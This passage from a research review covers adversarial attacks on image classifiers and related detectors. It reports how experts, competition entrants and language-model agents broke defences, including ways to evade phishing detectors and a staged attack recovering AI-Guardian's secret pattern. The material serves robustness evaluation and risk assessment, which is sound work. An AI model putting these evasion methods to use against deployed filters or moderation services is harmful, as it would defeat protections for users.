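This protection depends on the attack used in training. The single-step methods described earlier can fail completely against stronger attacks. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported robust accuracy of 80%, but the training used a weak attack, and BPDA reduced the figure to 30%. ME-Net with adversarial training ended at 32%, while the same architecture with adversarial training alone had over 40%. In both cases, the extra defence seems to have weakened the training attack and made the network less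 robust.

Certified defences also hold within their limits, because no attack can disprove a correct proof. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no current defence combines guarantees, practical robustness and scalability. It describes adversarial training as scaling poorly with model size, but AdvXL, which has a billion weights, suggests that adversarial training can scale for those who can pay for the computation.

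### Can hand-made attacks give comparable results?

How well a tailored attack works depends on who wrote it and how long they kept trying. Suppose network X scores 60% under AutoAttack and 50% after a skilled team has worked on it, while network Y scores 55% under AutoAttack and nobody has tried anything else. Ranking by the lowest known figure puts Y first, perhaps only because nobody has examined it closely. This is a real problem because re-evaluations are rare. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that only one paper re-evaluated existing defences for every ten that proposed new ones. Croce and colleagues point to RobustML, an earlier website that relied entirely on attacks submitted by volunteers and received too few to stay up to date.

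Tramèr and colleagues argue that no fixed attack can settle whether a defence works, because for any attack someone can build a weak defence that stops it. AutoAttack had been run on four of the thirteen defences they studied, and it only partly succeeded against two that their own attacks broke completely. Croce and Hein, who created AutoAttack, call it a minimal test.

A standard attack is good for ranking networks that have ordinary gradients and no randomness, and RobustBench admits only such networks. It is poor evidence that a new kind of defence works at all. RobustBench publishes both a network's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy that any attack has reached. Anyone judging a claim of robustness should ask for both figures, and ask who wrote the adaptive attack and what they tried before giving up.

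## How much skill and time people need

The skill and time an attack takes depend on the target. Running a published attack on an undefended model is mostly ordinary programming. An attacker trying to get past a deployed service has to understand the files or messages it handles and the other safeguards around the classifier. Breaking a new defence requires a good understanding of why attacks fail.

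Researchers have published little data on how long any of these tasks takes. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences. They found that 57% tried to measure some kind of resource use, but these papers often left out people's time and expertise. They suggest estimating the time from the edit history of an attack's code. No controlled experiment appears to have timed people attacking deep image classifiers, so the evidence comes from single cases, competitions and one study of spam.

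### Running a published attack on an undefended model

The attacker needs a trained model, some pictures and enough Python to connect them to an attack library. A first attempt with sensible settings usually works on an ordinary network, and the attacker can see immediately whether it worked.

A tester needs to know more, because a failed attack may only mean that the settings were wrong.

*Introducing the XLab AI Security Guide* describes a course that has its own software package and gives an idea of what a beginner has to learn. The section on image models teaches FGSM, PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack, Square Attack and ensemble attacks. It also covers defensive distillation and robustness testing on CIFAR-10. Someone who only wants to fool an undefended network could skip most of this.

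The closest available figure for working time comes from an expert, Carlini (2020), who recorded his screen in *Realtime Screen Recording of Breaking a Defense to Adversarial Examples* while attacking a defence whose code he had never seen. After setting up his tools, he took 17 minutes to write a standard PGD attack and confirm that it matched the results in the developers' paper. A beginner would need longer to write the same code, but could use a library instead.

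Some attacks don't require programming. Gilmer and colleagues collected examples of people fooling a hot-dog recognition app, apparently without any expertise. Such an app gives its result immediately, so anyone can keep trying until something works.

### Breaking a new defence

The rest of Carlini's recording is the best available evidence on how long it takes to break a new defence. The defence in the recording was about to appear at a leading security conference. It planted deliberate weaknesses, called "trapdoors", in the network to attract attacks, so that a detector could recognise the resulting adversarial examples.

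The developers had shared their code, including a trained network. Carlini measured his progress by the detector's AUC, which is the chance that it gives a random adversarial picture a higher suspicion score than a random ordinary one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Minutes from the start | What Carlini did | Detector's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0–26 | Explained the defence and set up his tools | – |
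| 26–44 | Wrote and checked a standard PGD attack | – |
| 59–72 | Tuned the settings and slightly changed the loss | 0.40 |
| 74–116 | Made the attack switch between fooling the classifier and fooling the detector | 0.25 |
| 125–142 | Adjusted more settings and ran the attack for longer | 0.017 |

By the end, the detector nearly always scored the ordinary picture as more suspicious than the adversarial one. The developers could catch these particular adversarial pictures by reversing the detector's scores, but an attacker who knew this could aim for a middle score instead.

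Carlini concludes that people greatly overestimate how hard it is to break published defences, and that the work is often mechanical. The work may be mechanical for him because he has broken so many defences. A newcomer would first have to learn to recognise gradient masking and to design a loss for a particular defence.

Two and a half hours is also probably near the low end for an expert. It excludes any time Carlini spent reading about the defence before he opened the code, and he did not have to train a network, which he later had to do for the first two versions of Sabre. One successful session also can't show how long experts spend on defences they fail to break.

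### Evading detectors in a competition

Competitions are more like attacks on a deployed service, because the contestants do not have the model. In the 2021 anti-phishing track of the Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition (MLSEC), contestants received ten phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords, and had to get them past seven detectors. They could rewrite a page's HTML in any way that left its appearance in a browser unchanged.

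CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) gives the rules and results. The company supplied the detectors, which returned the probability that a page was phishing. Contestants earned one point each time they got a detector's probability for a page below 0.1, up to a maximum of 70 points. In a tie, the team with fewer queries won.

The company's own testers, who knew something about how the detectors worked, reached the maximum after "a few days of intense effort" and about 5,000 queries. Four of the nine contestants also reached it. The organisers gave Apruzzese and colleagues the submission dates for these four:

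| Place | Points | Queries | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 |
| 2 | 70 | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 |
| 3 | 70 | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 |
| 4 | 70 | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 |
| 9 | 3 | 110,222 | – | – |

The contestant who came last made more than 300 times as many queries as the winners but scored only three points, so making many queries doesn't make up for the lack of a good idea.

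Ryan Reeves, who came third, worked alone. He went down a list of popular websites until he found a page that all seven detectors accepted, Adobe's home page. He then encoded each phishing page as text and hid it in a copy of Adobe's page, with a script that restored the phishing page when a browser opened the file. His method required a good knowledge of HTML and JavaScript, but hardly any of machine learning.

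The winners, a team from the security company Kaspersky, also encoded the phishing pages and mixed the code with lines from the Bible so that the characters looked more like normal text. They had avoided encoding at first because the original phishing pages often used it. According to their account on Securelist, they tried it only in the last hours of the competition.

Apruzzese and colleagues compare the 42 days that two people took to win with the 12 days that Reeves took alone. They call this an eightfold difference, although 84 person-days is seven times 12. These are calendar days, and nobody recorded how many hours the contestants worked. The winners also waited to see how many queries their rivals needed. The dates that Gao, Samtani and Ampel give for the 2022 competition also span six weeks, so the winners' 42 days mainly reflect the length of the contest.

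Query counts are a poor measure of effort, as the comparison shows. The fourth-placed team probably automated its attack, which took many queries but little human work. The winners used few queries because the rules rewarded it, and spent more time on each query. An attacker whose target allows unlimited queries would have no reason to do the same.

Knowledge of the subject mattered in MLSEC's 2020 malware track as well. Some contestants submitted malware detectors, and others tried to get 50 malicious programs past them. The best submitted detector blocked 77% of the altered programs, but the winning attackers got all 50 past every detector by embedding each one in another program. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the winners as saying that more complex methods exist but that known, simple ones were enough.

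### What a real service adds

A real service gives an attacker much less help than these competitions did. The 2017 attack on Clarifai took about a minute per picture, but that was only the running time of a finished program. One of the three main case studies by Apruzzese and colleagues describes the harder case of a spammer trying to post a forbidden picture on Facebook. The spammer has to get past four layers of defence:

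- Automation: Facebook looks for signs that a program is acting instead of a person, which stops most attacks that rely on rapid queries.
- Access: it checks whether the account is fake or stolen.
- Activity: it looks for behaviour typical of spammers, such as posting very quickly.
- Application: classifiers examine the content itself, including models that detect nudity or hate speech.

Most research on adversarial examples concerns classifiers like those in the last layer. Spammers usually can't tell which layer blocked them, and may get different responses to the same picture. Someone who is good at PGD but can't run convincing accounts will probably fail before the classifier matters.

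A single post earns a spammer very little, so spammers have to post in bulk, which makes them easier to detect. A person who needs to get only one picture through can behave like an ordinary user and avoid much of this detection. The case study is an insider's description, since one of its authors worked at Facebook's parent company, and it includes no figures for how often each layer works.

Konstantin Berlin, then head of AI at the security company Sophos, made a similar point in a 2022 online discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce. He said that criminals have to build a tool that produces many different attacks with no common feature for defenders to recognise, and that finding an adversarial example is not the expensive part. He expected Sophos to block most published attacks within hours if criminals used them on a large scale, forcing the attackers to rewrite their tool.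 A criminal business therefore has to spend time on continual repairs as well as on the first successful attack.

### Untrained people against a spam filter

One experiment observed many people trying to evade a classifier, although the classifier was a spam filter, not an image network. Ke, Li and Vorobeychik (2016), in *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion*, recruited 265 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Each participant received a spam or phishing email and had 20 attempts to edit it so that it passed the filter while staying close to the original. After each attempt, they learned whether the email had passed and, if it had, its score. Participants earned between $1 and $5 per task, depending on their best score.

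The filter blocked 77% of the edited emails, but participants improved with practice. Changes of one or two letters made up over 45% of their edits, while synonyms made up less than 3%.

In some tasks, the researchers reversed the filter's answer at random 10% of the time. This noise raised the share of blocked emails to 82%, apparently because participants had trouble learning from unreliable answers. If that figure includes the reversed answers, the filter would have blocked about 90% without them, because the reversals let through more emails than they blocked. But the noise also makes the filter misclassify some ordinary email.

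Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016) used these emails to compare people with automated attacks in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*. They found that people with 20 queries were significantly less effective than the automated attacks, and concluded that automated attacks probably overestimate the risk in many settings.

However, the comparison was unequal because the automated attacks used the filter's internal score, while the participants had only 20 answers to learn from. The participants were also not professional spammers and had little money at stake.

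Sources also disagree about which kind of filter the experiment used. Li and colleagues describe it as a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a boundary. Ke and colleagues say they used naive Bayes, which combines the evidence from each word separately. If Ke and colleagues are right, the comparison tested people's emails on a different kind of filter from the one they had learned to evade.

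The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that untrained people do badly with few attempts and little feedback. It provides little evidence about experts and none about how well people would do against an image classifier.

### What real attackers do

To find out whether criminals use adversarial examples, Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and a search for "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

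They then studied a commercial phishing detector that uses several image classifiers to examine screenshots of web pages. In July 2022, it examined hundreds of thousands of pages and passed 9,174 to human analysts because it was unsure about them. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these, stopping when they had found 100 that could be adversarial examples. These were the most common tricks, and some pages used more than one:

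| Trick | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Changing the style of the company's name | 25 |
| Blurring the logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| Leaving out the company's name | 16 |
| Leaving out the logo | 13 |
| Using a different logo | 12 |
| Stretching the logo | 11 |

Other pages had misspelled words such as "Passwrd" or patterned backgrounds. Phishers have used tricks like these for decades to confuse software that reads text in pictures, and none of them requires computing a gradient or knowing how a neural network works.

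The paper's title is based on this, together with the Facebook case and the 2021 competition. The economic argument behind the title is strong, because criminals have little reason to learn optimisation if blurring a logo works.

elShehaby and Matrawy rely on Apruzzese and colleagues for their point that nobody has concrete evidence of a real gradient attack on an intrusion detector.

### Why the lack of known cases is weak evidence

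The phishing study would probably have missed a good gradient attack. The researchers examined only pages that the detector was unsure about, and a successful attack might well have made it confident that the page was harmless. They also judged the pages by eye, and changes of a few pixel levels are hard to see. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out gradient attacks, and say that the only way to be certain how an attacker made a page would be to ask them.

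Few organisations are equipped to notice such attacks either. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 28 companies in which most participants did not know how to answer questions about attacks on machine learning. The participants' main worry was poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data.

Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, interviewed 15 people who worked with machine learning at European start-ups. Nine of the 14 who gave their education had a doctorate, but most interviewees did not understand adversarial machine learning well enough to secure a working system, and more than a third felt insecure about the subject. They often confused attacks on models with ordinary computer security, so that one might start talking about adversarial examples and end up talking about encryption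 keys.

Bieringer and colleagues also found signs of semi-automated fraud against machine learning systems. Their sample is small and includes no large companies, after two multinationals refused to take part. But companies probably don't record many adversarial examples if their machine learning specialists can't clearly describe one.

Whether attackers compute gradients may also matter less than it seems. Nasr and colleagues, who attacked Google's file classifier Magika, point out that an attacker could run almost the same search by trying random changes and keeping the best. This attack would need more trials, but a defender would still have to stop it.

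The evidence that attackers often succeed without gradients is much stronger than the evidence that nobody uses gradients. Low-effort tricks are popular because they work, so better defences against these tricks could push attackers towards more technical methods.

### What access outsiders have

Skill is of little use to an attacker who cannot access the model. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI, mostly at companies based in Europe and North America, about what a third party could see or do.

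Only 4.1% of respondents said that outsiders could both access the model and submit inputs to it, as a white-box attack requires. For attacks that don't require access to the model, the share rises to 34.6%. About a quarter of respondents said that outsiders had no access to the data, the model or its outputs. Another 7.4% let outsiders submit inputs but not see the outputs, which rules out attacks that learn from those outputs.

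The respondents also said how many queries an outsider could make:

| Queries allowed | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | 15.6% |
| No answer | 19.1% |

Research has concentrated on the middle of this range. Most of the black-box attacks that Grosse and colleagues compared needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, and fewer than 5% of the respondents' models had a query limit in that range. An attack that needs several thousand queries, such as a long run of HopSkipJump, would be possible on at most 24% of the models. Square Attack needed a median of 11 queries on one ImageNet network, so it could fit within some of the stricter limits if the service also returns scores.

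These figures describe what companies intend to allow. They exclude employees and customers with special access, as well as attackers who open several accounts. Many of the models also handle data other than images, so query counts from ImageNet are only a rough guide.

An attacker without access may still be able to find a good surrogate. Almost half of respondents (48.1%) said they take a model from another organisation and train it further on their own data. If the original model is public, an attacker who identifies it can download it and use it as a surrogate with the same architecture. A matching architecture mattered most for transfer in the tests by Alecci and colleagues. Identifying the model may take some investigation, though.

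## How far AI agents reduce the skill and time

Carlini's recording suggests that much of the work of breaking a defence is routine for an expert, so software might be able to do some of it. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) treated an adaptive attack as a combination of reusable parts, such as loss functions, attack settings and changes to the network, and used a program to search for a combination that worked. Language models can go further, because they can read a defence's code and write new attack code for it.

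### GPT-4 under an expert's direction

In *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, Carlini (2023) broke the AI-Guardian defence by telling OpenAI's language model GPT-4 what code to write. AI-Guardian had just appeared at a leading security conference, and its developers claimed 98% robustness.

AI-Guardian defends an image classifier by overwriting certain pixels of each picture with a secret pattern. The defender trains the network to give a scrambled answer whenever the pattern is present, and the system translates that answer back. For example, the network might label a handwritten 7 with the pattern as "2", which the system translates to "7". Adversarial examples made for the network alone should then fail against the complete system. The attacker has the network's weights, which may be public, and can query the complete system for its scores.

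The attack recovers the secrets in three stages:

1. Query the system with a black picture, then with 784 pictures that each have one pixel lit. If lighting a pixel does not change the scores, the system overwrites that pixel.
2. For each pair of digits, spend ten attack steps on the bare network looking for a single change that turns pictures of one digit into the other. The defender's training makes it unusually easy to turn a digit into its scrambled answer, so the easiest target reveals the scrambling.
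3. Guess the pattern, and adjust the guess by gradient descent until a copy of the system gives the same scores as the real one.

Each stage worked perfectly on 100 networks that Carlini trained for the purpose. On the developers' own models, the full attack produced the chosen wrong digit 92% of the time at a budget of 0.25 and reduced accuracy to zero.

The expert and the model made very different contributions:

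| Part of the work | Carlini | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a weak target | Noticed impossible results in the developers' paper | Nothing |
| Planning the attack | Worked out the three stages, after several false starts | Nothing |
| Rebuilding the defence before its code was available | Described it in words | Wrote the network and the training code |
| Writing the attack | Gave instructions and fixed simple bugs by hand | Wrote the code, usually in under a minute per request |
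| Dealing with failure | Recognised which ideas were wrong | Carried out bad ideas as readily as good ones |

One of the impossible results was that attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time at a budget of 2.0. Colour values run only from 0 to 1, so a budget of 2.0 doesn't limit the attack at all.

Carlini had "no doubt" that writing the code himself would have been faster than using GPT-4. He had previously advised four undergraduates, new to the subject, who wrote all the code to break several defences. GPT-4 worked faster than they did and did not need to be taught the common attacks, but it kept making the same kinds of error after he corrected them. In 2023, then, a language model could replace a junior programmer on this task, but it still needed direction from someone who knew what to try.

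### A test without the expert

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether AI agents could produce adversarial examples without human help when given a defence's source code. An agent here is a language model that can run code, read the results and decide what to do next.

The researchers searched about 612,000 scientific papers and picked out 211 distinct defences with public code. Most of the code still did not run after a few hours of manual work, often because it needed outdated software or lacked instructions. The researchers got the defences from 46 papers working, which gave them 51 implementations. They added 24 more from a self-study course, whose developers had rewritten published defences to make them easy to analyse.

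For each defence, the agent had to alter 1,000 pictures. The L∞ budget was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.3 for MNIST. The researchers counted a defence as broken if its accuracy on altered pictures fell below half its accuracy on unaltered ones. They set no limit on attempts or computation.

Simply asking a model for an attack did not work. Three models failed on every defence, even with eight attempts each. When the models could see the output of their code and revise it up to 30 times, they broke three defences between them. The researchers then built an agent that worked through four steps, much as a human attacker would:

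1. Write a function that takes a picture and returns the defence's class probabilities (the forward pass).
2. Make this function differentiable, so that it gives usable gradients.
3. Run FGSM to check that the gradients lead towards adversarial examples.
4. Extend FGSM to a multi-step attack such as PGD.

The table shows the number of real defences, out of 51, on which each model completed each step. A defence counts as broken if the model completed the last step.

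| Step | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 12 | 18 | 14 | 15 | 31 |
| Usable gradients | 9 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 22 |
| FGSM | 6 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| PGD | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| Average robust accuracy | 72.7% | 76.6% | 78.5% | 67.2% | 63.5% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of these models, failed on 40 defences. On 20 of them it never got past the forward pass, which takes ordinary programming and no knowledge of adversarial examples. Many defences processed images in complicated ways that the agent could not rewrite in the required form. With some randomised defences, it had a correct solution but rejected it because the outputs did not match exactly.

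Another 18 failures came at the next two steps, mostly because of gradient masking. In one case, the agent wrapped a troublesome operation in a block of code and made up a gradient for it, the sum of the input pixels, which was useless for guiding the attack. An expert would probably have tried BPDA instead.

No model broke any of the 16 defences written in TensorFlow 1, an old version of Google's machine learning software. The agents kept calling functions that this version does not have, and spent most of their time on the resulting errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of the other 35 defences, or 31%.

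Giving the agent the paper that described the defence did not improve its results and sometimes made them worse, probably because the agent got stuck on the code before the description became useful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate also fell when o3-mini, a model designed for step-by-step reasoning, gave it advice after every five actions.

### Comparison with expert attacks

Some of the same defences appeared in the expert re-evaluations described earlier. The comparison is rough because the networks are not always identical.

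| Defence | Accuracy without an attack | Lowest accuracy by an agent | Expert or standard attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 85.0% | 2.0% | 0.16%, on a version with adversarial training |
| Sabre, version 3 | 87.9% | 18.6% | 0% on CIFAR-10 |
| TRADES | 85.4% | 57.2% | 53.08% |
| Trapdoors | 37.7% | 37.7% | Carlini got past the detector in about two and a half hours |

The agent's attack on Sabre counted as successful, but it left the defence with higher accuracy than Carlini's attack did. Two models produced pictures that had no effect on the trapdoor defence, and the results include no score for the other models. However, the benchmark's copy of this defence classified only 37.7% of unaltered pictures correctly, so it may not have been working as its developers intended.

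The result for TRADES shows a problem with the scoring. An attack on this network counted as successful only if it brought accuracy below 42.7%, but AutoAttack leaves a similar network at 53.08%. The agent came within about four points of AutoAttack and still failed. At least half a dozen of the 46 papers propose forms of adversarial training, and probably nobody can break most of these networks under the benchmark's rule. The highest possible score is therefore well below 100%.

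### The cost of an attempt

Language model charges for each attempt to break a defence ranged from an average of $0.51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $3.74 with o1. An attacker also has to pay for failed attempts, so the cost per success is higher. If these averages apply equally to the real defences, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about $4 for each one it broke (six successes in 51 attempts), and o1 cost about $64 (three successes).

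The running time is less clear. Carlini and colleagues write that the agent needs between 24 and 56 hours "to completely evaluate each of the 75 defenses" on a machine with one graphics card. This could mean the time for one defence or for the whole set:

| Reading | Time per defence | Time for all 75, one after another |
|---|---|---|
| 24–56 hours for each defence | 24–56 hours | 75–175 days |
| 24–56 hours for the whole set | 19–45 minutes | 24–56 hours |

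The time more plausibly covers the whole set. Otherwise, each model would have needed months on one machine, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have worked for at least a day on about 50 cents of model use. But the wording is ambiguous, so a cost estimate that depends on running time would need a measured one.

Under either reading, these figures leave out the human work of designing the agent and of getting old code to run, which took up to a few hours per defence and often failed. An attacker can reuse the agent, but has to get each new target running.

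### Final results and the gap between teaching code and real code

The final version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) includes results for a newer model, Claude Opus 4, and for a combination of agents. The row for Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes from the first version.

| Agent | Teaching versions broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
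| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate on real defences is slightly uncertain, because the first version gives both six and nine successes out of 51 (12% and 18%). The score for the combination of agents presumably counts a defence as broken if any one of them succeeded. This is a reasonable measure of the threat, because an attacker can run several agents and use whichever result works.

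The gap between the two columns seems to come mainly from the code. The teaching versions are simplified copies of real published defences. In a research project, the important step may be among a thousand unrelated lines, and the project may depend on software that has since changed. *Auto-ART* gives a similar explanation and suggests letting agents look up the documentation for the libraries they use, which might well have helped with the TensorFlow defences.

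Part of the gap may also arise because the two sets do not contain matched pairs of the same defences, and because the real set includes adversarially trained networks that nobody can break under the scoring rule. If there are six of these networks, the best combination broke about 19 of the remaining 45 defences, or 42%.

The models' ranking also depended on whether the code was a teaching version or a real defence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on teaching versions but better on real defences. Opus 4 was only slightly ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on teaching versions but broke more than twice as many real defences. A model's score on teaching versions is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on real code.

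### Attacks the models may have seen before

Researchers had already published attacks on many of these defences, including k-winners-take-all and Sabre. Language models learn from a large part of the public internet, so an agent that breaks one of these defences may be partly recalling an expert's explanation of its weakness, or even the attack code.

Carlini and colleagues thought that this had little effect on their results, because success rates were low and giving the model the published attack paper did not significantly improve them. The second argument is stronger, but the agents they tested often failed before they could use the paper's advice. A model that can handle the programming would probably benefit more from knowing the published attack.

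Recall matters less to someone attacking an old defence, who only needs the attack to work. But a developer who wants to know whether agents can break a new defence should look at results on defences published after the model's training data ended. The researchers note that new defences appear constantly, so it should be possible to keep updating the benchmark.

### What 2026 models can probably do

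No AutoAdvExBench results for models released in 2026 appear to be public. The most recent model in the logs Carlini has posted, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 2025 figures therefore measure what early agents could do, and current agents are probably much better.

One reason to think so is general progress in programming. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes half the time, based on how long they take skilled people. In its February 2026 progress report, METR says that the tasks behind its original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, and describes capabilities as advancing rapidly.

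METR's tasks are mostly software work and do not measure the ability to break classifier defences. They do cover ordinary programming, the source of half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures. Carlini wrote in 2023 that breaking a published defence typically takes a few hours, which is within the usual range of METR's original tasks. But he cited his own break of the trapdoor defence, and work that takes him a few hours may take days for the people METR tests.

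There is also direct evidence that agents can improve on existing attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), agents repeatedly proposed, tested and revised algorithms for attacking language models, and their attacks outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The agents did much worse without a library of earlier attacks to build on.

The best agents of late 2026 would probably break more than 37% of the real defences, but how many more is unknown, particularly among defences with no published break.

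### What attackers gain

An attacker with the code and weights needs much less expertise than before. In 2023, the attacker had to know which attack to write. By 2025, an agent could sometimes choose and write one for a few dollars. Agents should also make it cheaper to repair an attack after a defender blocks it. Berlin described such repairs as a large part of a criminal's costs.

Agents still need access to the system they attack. In AutoAdvExBench, the agent has full white-box access, which outsiders rarely have, according to the survey by Grosse and colleagues. Agents in *AIRTBench* (2025) are closer to an outsider's position because they attack AI systems without seeing how they work. People have also solved its challenges, so researchers can compare agents with people directly. Neither benchmark includes the other layers of defence around a large service.

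### What defenders gain

Developers can use the same agents to test their own models, with the advantage that they have the weights, know how the code works and already have it running. A developer who gives the agent a working forward pass removes the step at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on 20 of the 51 defences.

Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, tested agents on routine security checks of small medical models. These predicted breast cancer diagnoses or deaths in intensive care from tables of patient data. The agent received a written specification but no working code, and had up to 40 turns to write and run four tests:

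- FGSM, using a surrogate to estimate the gradients;
- a simplified boundary attack from 50 starting points;
- an attempt to tell which patients' records were in the training data;
- a check of whether the predicted probabilities matched how often the outcomes occurred.

The agent then had to combine the results into one score and write a report. Each language model did this 18 times:

| Model | Correct reports | Total cost | Cost per run |
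|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18 of 18 | $8 | $0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 of 18 | $12 | $0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 11 of 18 | $27 | $1.50 |

GPT-4o's failures were basic, such as stopping before writing the report, submitting an empty file or making an arithmetic mistake in the final score. It also cost more than twice as much as either of the newer models, so a language model's price doesn't reliably predict what a finished test will cost.

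These results show that agents can reliably carry out a test someone else designed, but not that the test is a good one. Eniolade checked whether the agents' scores matched reference values, not whether a stronger attack existed. Some of the models had been trained against FGSM, which was also the only gradient attack in the specification. Such training can leave a network vulnerable to multi-step attacks, so an agent could follow this specification perfectly and still give a weak model a good score.

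Agents are more useful for finding failures in a defence than for confirming that it is robust. If an agent submits 1,000 altered pictures, a separate program can check in seconds that each stays within the allowed amount of change and that the defended classifier mislabels it, whether or not the agent understood what it was doing. A failed attack proves much less, since the agent may have got stuck on the code. Developers should therefore read the logs to find out where it stopped, and treat a failed attack as evidence of robustness only if the same agent can break a similar defence with a known weakness.

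Each attempt costs only a few dollars, so conference reviewers could also run an agent on every new defence that comes with code. Even the 2025 agents broke one version of Sabre, a defence that had passed expert review, although they may have benefited from Carlini's published attack.

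## Rating attacker effort in a risk assessment

A company that runs a classifier has to decide which attacks are worth paying to prevent, so it needs a way to compare how hard they are. Security evaluators have a standard method that assigns points to an attack for the time, skill, information, access and equipment it takes. They call the total its attack potential.

### How attack potential works

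The method comes from ISO/IEC 18045, an international standard for testing the security of products such as smart cards. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) is a free version, and the board confirms in its *CC Errata and Interpretation* (2024) that its texts match the ISO/IEC standards in technical wording. Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023), in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*, list the factors and points as follows:

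| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time, to find the weakness and use it | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 10, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted (shared between organisations) 3, sensitive (internal) 7, critical (known to a few people) 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0, up to a day 1, up to a month 4, longer 10 |
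| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

The 10 points for six months are probably a mistake, as the usual figure is 17. The score for window of opportunity also depends on how many targets the attacker has to reach. For example, up to 10 targets adds one point and up to 100 adds four.

| Total | Attack potential required | Feasibility rating for a vehicle |
|---|---|---|
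| 0–9 | Basic | High |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | High |
| 14–19 | Moderate | Medium |
| 20–24 | High | Low |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | Very low |

The two scales run in opposite directions, since an attack that requires high attack potential is difficult. The rating also determines what an evaluator has to report. *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, from the Swedish certification body FMV, gives the example of a level at which a product must resist attackers with Basic potential. At that level, the evaluator must list any remaining weakness that requires Enhanced-Basic potential to exploit, but can leave out those that require more.

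### Use in vehicle security

The right-hand column above is the scale of ISO/SAE 21434, a vehicle security standard released in August 2021, with the cut-offs that one of its annexes suggests. Manufacturers use the rating as one of six steps in a risk assessment. For a camera that reads road signs, the steps might go like this:

1. Identify the asset and what could go wrong with it. Here it is the sign reading, and a wrong reading could make the car drive through a junction.
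2. Identify the threat, such as someone altering a stop sign.
3. Rate the harm to road users as negligible, moderate, major or severe, separately for safety, money, operation and privacy.
4. List the ways to carry out the attack, such as stickers, a replacement sign or tampering with the camera's data.
5. Rate the feasibility of each way.
6. Combine the harm with the highest of the feasibility ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5.

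Manufacturers can choose their own formula or table for the last step. They can also rate feasibility without using attack potential. One alternative is based only on how close the attacker has to get, and remote attacks are rated the most feasible. Another uses four terms from CVSS, a common scoring system for software flaws, covering the attacker's distance, the attack's complexity, the privileges it requires and whether a user has to do something. Neither includes working time or equipment. An attack over the internet that takes a team of experts a year would be rated highly feasible by distance but Very low by attack potential, so the three methods are not interchangeable.

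### Three scored cases

The first attacker has downloaded an open image classifier with a new defence and wants to break it. Carlini's recorded attack on such a defence took two and a half hours, but most people would need time to study the code, so elapsed time is rated as up to a week (1 point). The attack requires an expert (6 points). The weights are public, access is unlimited and a gaming graphics card is standard equipment, so these factors add no points and the total is 7. Without the defence, a proficient programmer could break the classifier in a day with an attack library, for a total of 3.

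The second attacker wants a commercial moderation service to accept a forbidden picture, and sees only the labels it returns. The top contestants in the 2021 phishing competition took about one to two weeks from first submission to last, so time is rated "up to a month" (4). Expertise is again 6. The service's weights are secret, but a query attack doesn't use them, so knowledge is 0. The attacker has to spread the queries over several accounts and more than one day, so the window of opportunity is 4. The total is 14.

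The third attacker wants one model of car to miss a stop sign as it drives past. An expert (6) needs up to a month (4) to make and test the stickers. Some details of the sign reader are known only to the manufacturer and its suppliers (3). The attacker needs repeated use of a test site (4) and a car of the same model, which counts as specialised equipment (4). The total is 21.

### Replacing the expert with an agent

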